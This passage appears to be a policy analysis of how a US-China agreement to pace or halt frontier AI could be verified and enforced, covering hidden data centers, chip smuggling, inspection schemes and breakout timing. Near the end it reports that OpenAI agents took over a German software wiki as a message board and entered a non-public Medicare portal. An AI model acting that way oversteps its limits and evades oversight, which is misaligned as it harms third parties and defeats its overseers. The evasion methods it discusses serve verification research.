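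At 140 megawatts, the site is 14 times the satellite limit, so China would need an unusual place to hide it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might power a secret site without using the grid. It would still have to get rid of the heat. A good hiding place might be next to a large power station, which already releases several times as much heat as the site would.

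China could also split the chips among 20 sites. Each would draw 7 megawatts, below the limit for satellite detection, and there are far more buildings to check at that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. But training one model across 20 sites is harder than training it at one, and it requires more staff, more equipment and fast connections between the sites, any of which could expose the project.

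Newer chips would make concealment easier too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those from a year earlier. At that rate, in about six years the same computing would need less than 10 megawatts. But a treaty that tracked every new chip would keep the most efficient ones away from the secret site.

Inspectors would have the construction period plus 290 days to find a site built after the treaty began. Whether that is soon enough depends on the American lead, which Gan expects to last longer during a pause than its current size suggests. A site that China had finished and filled with chips before monitoring began would be more dangerous.

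### How many chips China already has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total. The 90 percent range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
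| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 |

The first three rows add up to the equivalent of about 1.8 million H100s inside China. A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official gave a total of 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025. If that figure uses the usual 16-bit measure, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. The two totals are close, but the difference of about 200,000 chips would fill two data centers like the one in the example.

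Chip smuggling is one of the largest uncertainties. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines an estimate based on chips that left legitimate supply chains with one based on sellers in China's gray market. Indictments and press reports describe nearly 300,000. Nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public, and Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

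This uncertainty weakens any baseline, the starting count that inspectors would compare with later ones. Inspectors could check every chip China declared, but to work out how many it hadn't declared, they would have to subtract the declared and worn-out chips from the total it had ever acquired. If China declared 1.5 million working chips and foreign estimates of its stock ranged from 1.5 million to 2 million, the hidden stock could be anything from zero to 500,000, enough for five sites like the one in the example.

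Even Nvidia has had trouble keeping track of its chips, and inspectors dealing with a hostile government would have a harder job. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers and had reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them. In late 2025 Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. It later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

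Grunewald also gives an example of a simple check that worked better. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power. All of Thailand's data centers combined had only a few hundred megawatts, so the order looked suspicious.

Chinese factories add relatively little to the country's stock of AI chips for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. But the shortage may ease, as TrendForce cites press reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun small-scale production of an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory and plans a large expansion in 2027. As China makes more chips, counting its stock will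 depend more on inspectors in Chinese factories.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to check whether countries declared everything they had made. South Africa gave up its bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspectors spent about two years comparing its declared uranium with old production records before they accepted its account. In 1992 they tested samples from North Korea and found that it had probably separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could similarly compare declared chips with sales records, serial numbers and electricity bills. China could help by declaring its smuggled chips, especially if Washington promised not to punish the buyers.

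A hidden stock of chips also becomes less useful over time, because chips fail and a secret site would have trouble replacing them if inspectors were tracking new ones. The risk to the United States would therefore be greatest in an agreement's first few years.

### Checking what declared chips compute

An agreement might let China run existing models for customers but not train new ones. The chips look the same from the outside in both cases, so inspectors need evidence of what the chips are computing.

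One proposed check has four steps:

1. Devices on the network cables record a short digital fingerprint of the data that pass between chips. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but it exposes any later change to them.
2. The operator declares what each job was.
3. Inspectors pick some jobs at random, and the operator sends the original data for those jobs to a neutral data center that both countries have inspected and guard together.
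4. Computers there compare the data with the fingerprints, rerun part of each job and report only whether it broke a rule.

Inspectors could rerun a random sample of a site's jobs instead of all of them. If ten of 1,000 jobs are forbidden and inspectors check 200, they have about an 89 percent chance of picking at least one of the ten. Power meters would help show whether the operator had left jobs off the list.

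Security features inside the chips could provide similar evidence, but one country would have to trust chips that the other had designed or could tamper with. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

Two companies have begun testing technology to verify how AI chips are used. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which reruns computations from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in saying that the technology can work, and Amodo's pilot is far smaller than a data center with 100,000 chips.

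Simpler measures are available sooner. Scher suggests slowing the connections between groups of chips, which would hamper large training runs much more than serving customers. Inspectors could also have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than an agreement that allows some kinds of training.

None of these methods shows whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with the 1987 missile treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell one type of missile from another. Researchers have no comparable measurement for what an AI system might do. They can check how much computing went into it, but a limit based on that amount might be set at the wrong level.

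### Inspectors, spies and whistleblowers

Inspectors could live near the largest data centers, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have lived near every American nuclear power plant since 1978. They would also need the right to visit other buildings at short notice. China could refuse them entry, but a treaty could make refusal itself a violation.

Inspectors would still need to know which buildings to visit, and people inside a secret project could tell them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers 28 ways to check limits on research. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against covert projects. He suggests offering whistleblowers asylum for their families and large rewards, such as the 10 to 30 percent of penalties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants.

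The offer of asylum might matter more in China, where the authorities could punish a whistleblower's relatives. Perhaps few people would take the risk. The Soviet biological weapons program went many years without a whistleblower, despite its huge staff.

Several weak detection methods can together give a good chance of finding a hidden site. Suppose satellites and power data have a 40 percent chance of exposing one within a year, while chip counts and human sources have a 30 percent chance each. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 71 percent (1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7). In the earlier example of China's choice, a 50 percent chance of timely detection was enough to make cheating unattractive.

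These percentages are invented, and the methods may not be independent. A government that put smuggled chips in a military bunker staffed by loyal officers would weaken all three at once.

### The Oxford study's estimates

In July 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues published *Verification for International AI Governance*, a long Oxford study of which agreements governments could verify and how soon. To avoid wishful thinking, the authors made four pessimistic assumptions:

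- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do.
- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to cover even that secret work in detail.

They concluded that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, though some would require heavy investment. They thought a few activities would probably remain very hard to check, especially the behavior of AI in weapons and other mobile devices. They also concluded that research and policy work done now would make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

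A restraint agreement would need rules on data center computing, which the study rates as not verifiable in 2025 but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Engineers might design, build and deploy external devices, such as the network monitors described above, in as little as several months. New features inside chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace much of the existing stock. According to the study, a robust system is possible within a few years if the main governments want one.

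The estimate of several months applies to a focused effort and is of little use in predicting how long Beijing would take to agree to foreign devices in its data centers. By December 2026, almost a year and a half after the study came out, the known pilots covered only a few racks. Supporters of a treaty can fairly reply that no government had made the serious effort the study called for. But an American president who wanted to sign a pacing agreement today could not rely on automated checks, so the agreement would have to start with inspectors, satellites and switched-off chips.

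The study also relies partly on satellites and intelligence to find undeclared sites. Its methods for checking computations work only on hardware that inspectors can reach, so they can't account for the uncounted chips.

### The thresholds in the draft halt agreement

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, shows how strict a full halt might be. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the limit for additional training of an existing model is lower, at 10^23. The table shows how quickly different numbers of H100s would reach these levels, at the rate used earlier.

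| Total operations | Draft rule | 16 chips | 100 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins | 18 days | 3 days | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 | Ban begins | 5 years | 290 days | 7 hours |
| 10^27 | Banned | 5,000 years | 800 years | 290 days |

One draft agreement would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips could replace some of the inspections. Governments would search for undeclared chips using sales records, mandatory reports, data on power use, spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The draft would also prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence or helps people evade the checks.

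The limits are low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Two well-known models from 2025 already exceeded the threshold for the ban, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Other advocates would set the threshold higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list one proposal that would ban training runs above 10^25 operations and two whose bans would start at 10^27.

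A low limit on training compute is much harder to verify than a high one. If training runs above 10^27 operations were banned, a cheater who wanted to finish one within 290 days would need 100,000 chips and a site that satellites could probably see. A limit of 10^24 could be broken in the same time with 100 chips in a shipping container. A halt would therefore depend heavily on the initial count of chips, which is the weakest part of the verification system.

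But a violation of that size might not matter much. Models trained on a few times 10^24 operations were in wide use in 2025 without giving anyone a decisive advantage. If superintelligence required 10^27 operations, inspectors could miss many small violations and still catch one large enough to threaten the United States. The low limit provides a margin of safety, though better algorithms would gradually eliminate it.

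### Better algorithms and copied models

In 2024, researchers estimated that improved methods had been halving the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued during a treaty, matching the performance of the hidden run of 10^27 operations would take an eighth as much compute after two years. A site with 12,500 chips could then do it in 290 days on about 18 megawatts. After another six months of progress, the site needed would be close to the satellite limit.

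The draft halt would restrict research, but research leaves few physical traces. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models required fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no way to find every cluster that small. In his 2025 talk, he called the ban on research one of the weak points of MIRI's plan.

Scher replies that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger and more visible clusters to find out which are useful. He adds that perhaps tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, and that most would stop if it became a crime. He guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. He also says inspectors could examine training runs at declared sites for unfamiliar methods, which would keep a secret team from using China's largest clusters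 to apply its discoveries.

These replies work better against independent researchers than against a government project, whose staff would be breaking the law on official orders. The replies also depend on people doing the research. Scher says that if AI systems could do it themselves, a covert project would need only compute.

Model weights are also easy to copy, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. If China had a copy of a model that could do AI research, a hidden site too small for frontier training might still make progress. An agreement that began before such models existed could try to prevent their development. Verification can't undo copying, so a later agreement would depend on how well companies had protected their models, and Scher doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced government.

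### What inspectors might learn

China might refuse inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. A foreign inspector could steal a model, learn about military work or find a weakness in a data center that saboteurs could later use. American companies and the Pentagon would have the same worries about Chinese inspectors. A list of every large cluster would also help an attacker choose targets.

The four-step check is meant to address this by having computers examine the secret data and report to inspectors only whether a job followed the rules. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI data centers away from other sensitive sites, so that inspections reveal less. For military computing, they suggest research on sealed containers of chips that governments could move to undisclosed locations after inspection.

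Harack and colleagues admit that no approach will protect secrets perfectly. The neutral data center would handle valuable information from both countries, which would make it an obvious target for spies. Each side would also have to trust that the other hadn't hidden a back door in the monitoring devices. The researchers suggest making these devices with older, simpler manufacturing methods, so that both countries could help produce them.

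Military sites will probably be the hardest to include, and a government that wanted to cheat would have a strong reason to use one. An agreement could exempt a small, fixed amount of military compute. The drawback is that each side would know how much the other could do in secret, but not what it was doing.

### Nuclear verification research before the treaties

Governments have worked on detection before agreeing on limits. In 1959 the Pentagon started Project Vela to learn how to detect secret nuclear explosions. The project helped set up about 120 standard seismic stations around the world and developed satellites to watch for tests in space. The 1963 test ban covered the atmosphere, space and the oceans but left out underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes.

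A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it took 16 years to come into force, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1986 private American scientists persuaded the Soviet Academy of Sciences to let them place seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. Two years later, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each government set off a nuclear explosion at its own site while experts from the other measured it. The two countries agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

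The research helped produce these agreements by giving negotiators methods that both sides had tested and showing them which limits they could check. Improved relations between the two countries also helped. If an early AI agreement is also restricted to limits that can be checked, it should probably cover the largest training runs and exclude small experiments.

According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on July 28, 2026, to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The US and China could start work on these tools before agreeing on a limit. Each could put monitoring devices on a few racks of ordinary servers, invite the other's engineers to try to fool the devices, and share the results.

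## What could the United States do if China cheated or stayed out?

Detecting a violation protects the United States only if it can respond before China overtakes it. An agreement can therefore survive some cheating, as long as the time needed to detect it and restart American labs is shorter than the American lead.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most late-2026 estimates of the US lead over China in AI range from a few months to nine months. In October, Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) described a lead of a few months in research. On November 27, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap in October at around 3 percent,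 the lowest on record.

These figures can all be roughly right. A percentage compares test scores, which bunch together once the best models answer most questions correctly. A lead in months estimates how long the follower needs to match what the leader can already do.

The American lead in compute is much larger. Parrack puts it at about 9 to 1, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at 10 to 1. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* put the American share of AI computing capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, or about 6 to 1.

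China's total compute reveals little about whether it could train one dangerous model. RAND explains that American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so China's chip shortage limits its experiments and its services to customers more than its ability to train a single competitive system. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the key question is whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab. According to the paper, China can match a training run on 100,000 chips and perhaps keep up as American clusters grow to 500,000. If training runs keep growing, a single one could need millions of chips by 2030, and the national shortage would then matter much more.

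### How much of China's progress is copied

According to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Anthropic urged tighter export controls in July, saying that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. The company has a commercial interest in this claim. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

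Nobody knows how good the Chinese models would have been without American outputs to learn from, and this is hard to determine from outside, but the answer matters a great deal for an agreement. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) considers instead what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. It separates China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. In the paper's view, distillation deserves the most attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

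Distillation probably helps China catch up more than it would help China get ahead. A Chinese lab can learn from what the best American model already does, but it would need its own research to go much further. If the United States halted development, China might therefore close most of the gap quickly and then slow down.

Theft could be worse. Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets, and that American labs are not on course to keep out a determined government. If China did this just before a halt, a president who believed the United States was eight months ahead might have no lead.

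### Five months to detect, two to restart

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead when both countries halt, and China starts a secret project on the first day. Inspectors find it after five months, and American labs need two more months to restart. By then, a project moving at China's normal speed would have made seven months of progress, leaving China one month behind. If detection had taken seven months, China would be one month ahead.

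The example pessimistically assumes that China would advance quickly. A project limited to hidden chips might advance at half the normal rate, which would leave the United States four and a half months ahead. If a follower would need 12 months to reach a frontier that had stopped advancing, as Gan estimates, the United States would be five months ahead.

The example optimistically assumes that the president acts as soon as the evidence arrives. After the M-11 missile shipments, the US government hesitated for years. In this example, even a two-month argument over the evidence would put China ahead.

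The same delay would do more harm if research were faster. Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up its own development. In August, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration, according to IFP. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

If AI doubled the speed of research, seven months of cheating would give China 14 months of progress at the old pace, taking it from eight months behind to six months ahead.

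The result is better for the United States if the agreement only slows research. Suppose both countries promise to work at half speed, but China secretly works at full speed. The table shows which country is ahead after the same seven months, and by how many months of progress at the pre-agreement pace.

| | US halts | US works at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Research at its old pace | US ahead by 1 | US ahead by 4.5 |
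| AI doubles the pace of research | China ahead by 6 | US ahead by 1 |

Slowing to half speed also provides less time for safety. Over those seven months, it delays American progress by three and a half months, while a halt delays it by seven.

China could also pull ahead without gaining a decisive advantage. Bauschard argues that the important difference is in what each side can do, such as launching a cyberattack that the other cannot detect or recover from. Anthropic would reply that such differences appear quickly. It says a government with a new capability in autonomous targeting or finding software flaws could put it to use "in weeks, not years."

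The United States might be able to catch up because it has more compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that speed, the United States could make up the six-month deficit in the table in a little over three months. But China's models would be better by then, and if they sped up Chinese research by the same factor, the American advantage would disappear.

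### Terms that would speed up the response

Negotiators could let the United States respond faster by making each country's obligations conditional. American limits would apply only while China allowed the agreed inspections and stayed within its own limits. The treaty could also list events that would automatically release the other country from its obligations, such as a refused inspection or the disappearance of 50,000 chips, so the president would not have to prove that Beijing had ordered a violation.

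The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a similar mechanism. Any of the main participants could start a process that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. China and Russia rejected the move and said they were not bound by it. Lifting an AI limit would be easier than carrying out sanctions, since American labs could resume the restricted work without anyone else's cooperation.

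Automatic release is risky because a false alarm could restart the race. A treaty could reduce this risk by releasing the United States from its limits in stages. For example, if inspectors could not explain a Chinese data center's power use, American labs could move from half speed to three-quarters speed while the two governments investigated.

The two-month restart also depends on what the labs do in the meantime. Parrack's version of pacing would cap labs' compute for frontier research while letting them keep serving customers. IFP would likewise move chips and staff from the riskiest research to applying existing AI and making it safer. Under either plan, the data centers would keep running and the engineers would stay in practice. Labs that continued safety research would also know more about controlling their models if they had to speed up. A long halt that shut down the chips and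 dispersed the staff would be much harder to reverse.

Beijing would worry that American labs could use this readiness for a breakout of their own.

MIRI's draft halt agreement relies on stopping a cheater, whereas a release clause would let the other side race again. If any country moves toward superintelligence, the others can respond with sanctions, then cyber operations, then the seizure or disabling of its hardware. A country that withdraws has to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters and other assets useful for building superintelligence. Stopping the cheater is better if loss of control is the main danger, but it could mean attacking a nuclear power. An American president who wanted the option of racing again would probably reject the 12-month withdrawal rule.

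Sanctions alone are too slow to stop a breakout, and they cannot take back a model that China has already trained. They would be useful mainly as a deterrent, because they would make it worse for China to get caught. Washington would have to hold some penalties in reserve, which it failed to do with the Phase One tariffs. Keeping chip controls during an agreement would limit the size of a secret project, but it would also remove one of the concessions that might persuade China to join.

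### A coalition that controls the chips

If China refused to join, the United States could still try to slow China's AI development. In a post about countries that stay out of its proposed halt, MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could stop outsiders from building superintelligence.

The coalition would deny outsiders chips and the machines to make them, so their supply would gradually shrink as their existing chips wore out. It would also bar its own citizens and companies from helping with forbidden research anywhere. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing for useful applications, while those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage.

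This could plausibly restrain most countries, but MIRI expects China to be a founding member. It says producing the most advanced AI hardware outside the coalition would be "virtually impossible" if China, the United States and their close allies all joined. It also concedes that a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the second-place country would catch up and continue.

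China's own chip industry is still weak. Huawei's output is already tiny beside Nvidia's, and its share is expected to halve in 2027, according to an analysis that Anthropic cites. SMIC, China's main manufacturer of advanced chips, gets fewer working chips from its process and worse performance than TSMC, according to *why america wins* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028 because it lacks extreme ultraviolet machines. But the group also says that weak enforcement of American controls could let China make significant quantities of its own chips.

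These figures are encouraging for a race but less so for a halt. Huawei's share can fall while its output rises, because Nvidia is growing faster. If the coalition stopped training larger models, China would only have to reach a fixed target instead of keeping up with Nvidia. Its existing stock of chips, equivalent to well over a million H100s, is probably large enough for that.

Slowing down is more realistic than halting if China stays out. Suppose chip controls and action against distillation reduced Chinese progress to 60 percent of normal American speed. The table shows how long an eight-month American lead would last.

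| Chinese speed | US halts | US works at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of normal American speed | 8 months | 16 months |
| 60% of normal American speed | 13 months | 80 months |

At 60 percent speed, the United States could keep its lead indefinitely. The 80-month figure shouldn't be taken literally, since Chinese chipmaking would probably improve long before then. But it shows why the same controls would let the United States slow down for far longer than it could halt. The controls would require lasting cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies would lose sales in China.

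### Proposals that start without China

Several American proposals begin with steps that don't depend on Beijing. Amodei's September plan has three, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
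3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible" and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. The second step therefore has a time limit unless the third succeeds. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think Beijing's hostile reaction to the essay probably reflects geopolitics and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

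The second step could fail for reasons unrelated to China. Leicht points out that if one major American developer ignored an industry agreement, almost as much risk would remain as without one. The companies would also need a definition of paced research, a way to check compliance and a government willing to enforce it. Trump had shown no interest in enforcement.

Amodei's sequel of November 30 is mostly about American law. He proposes required risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its successors, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Internationally, he wants Washington to seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." He also asks for three bills. *On Dario's Second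 Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

The AI Futures Project modeled how much time these measures would gain in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if used throughout | About 2 weeks |

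The longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's other step, a six-week delay in training its next model, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain, but all the delays are shorter than an eight-month lead. The United States could probably adopt the measures and remain ahead even if China did nothing.

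Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than any American lead could cover. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing, while Washington tried to slow China down.

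OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's sequel. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, labs would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up.

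The suggested limit would be measured by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. That would be a serious weakness in an agreement with China, since a lab could hide a model's real abilities without hiding any chips. Chinese labs could ignore the limit at first without weakening it, because they are behind. Once they reached it, they would have to stop too, or American labs would have to give up either the limit or their lead.

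The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States prepare to verify a slowdown before deciding whether to have one. If automated AI research passed a threshold that careful analysis had linked to severe risks, the government would encourage companies to move resources to safer work. IFP's 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing center, a consortium to build verification tools, and a data center whose computations outsiders could fully check. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign compute without consent.

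| Proposal | What it requires of China |
|---|---|
| Amodei's first two steps | Nothing |
| Amodei's third step | Agreement on limits and a way to verify them |
| Amodei's November legislation | Nothing |
| OpenAI's limits | Nothing until Chinese labs approach them, then the same restraint |
| IFP's preparations | Joint work on guidelines and verification in the existing dialogue |

Only one of IFP's 23 recommendations requires anything of China, so the rest would be useful even if Beijing refused to talk. They would not slow AI by themselves, but in the breakout example, each month saved by better detection would add a month to the American margin.

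### Racing and denying China technology

The main alternative is to keep racing while denying China chips and models. This policy has achieved a good deal. American companies have far more compute, and Chinese executives complain about the shortage. Anthropic quotes one who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge." The recent estimates of a nine-month gap suggest tighter enforcement may be working, though heavy American spending on data centers would also widen the gap.

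Racing also has drawbacks. Chip controls push China to develop its own hardware, and they make American safety proposals look like attempts to contain it. If China stays close behind anyway, labs in both countries have more reason to skip precautions, as Anthropic itself warns. The company says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of last year.

Denial also does not stop American systems from escaping control. Parrack writes that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations of unwanted activity by its agents. The agents had taken over a German software wiki to use as a message board and entered a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Parrack therefore thinks a steadier pace might slow the United States little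 or not at all overall.

Defenders of racing reply that losing the lead would be worse than any of this. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who says the United States should be as careful as possible but cannot slow down. Thiessen writes that if the Soviets had taken the lead in missiles during the Cold War, the United States could have built more missiles. But better AI helps build better AI, so Brose thinks a country that fell behind might never catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, also agrees with Trump's view of the contest.

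Brose's argument is a good reason for the United States not to slow down so much that it loses its lead, especially just before AI can do most AI research, but a weaker reason not to slow down at all. If leads do compound, the United States should already be pulling away and could slow down somewhat without falling behind. AI that rapidly improves itself would also be the hardest kind to control, so mistakes would be most dangerous when the case for speed is strongest.

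The remaining disagreement is largely about how long safety work would take. Anthropic hopes to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months through stricter denial, which might cover the extra year or two that Amodei wants. That lead would not cover the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary. The United States would need China's agreement for a delay that long.
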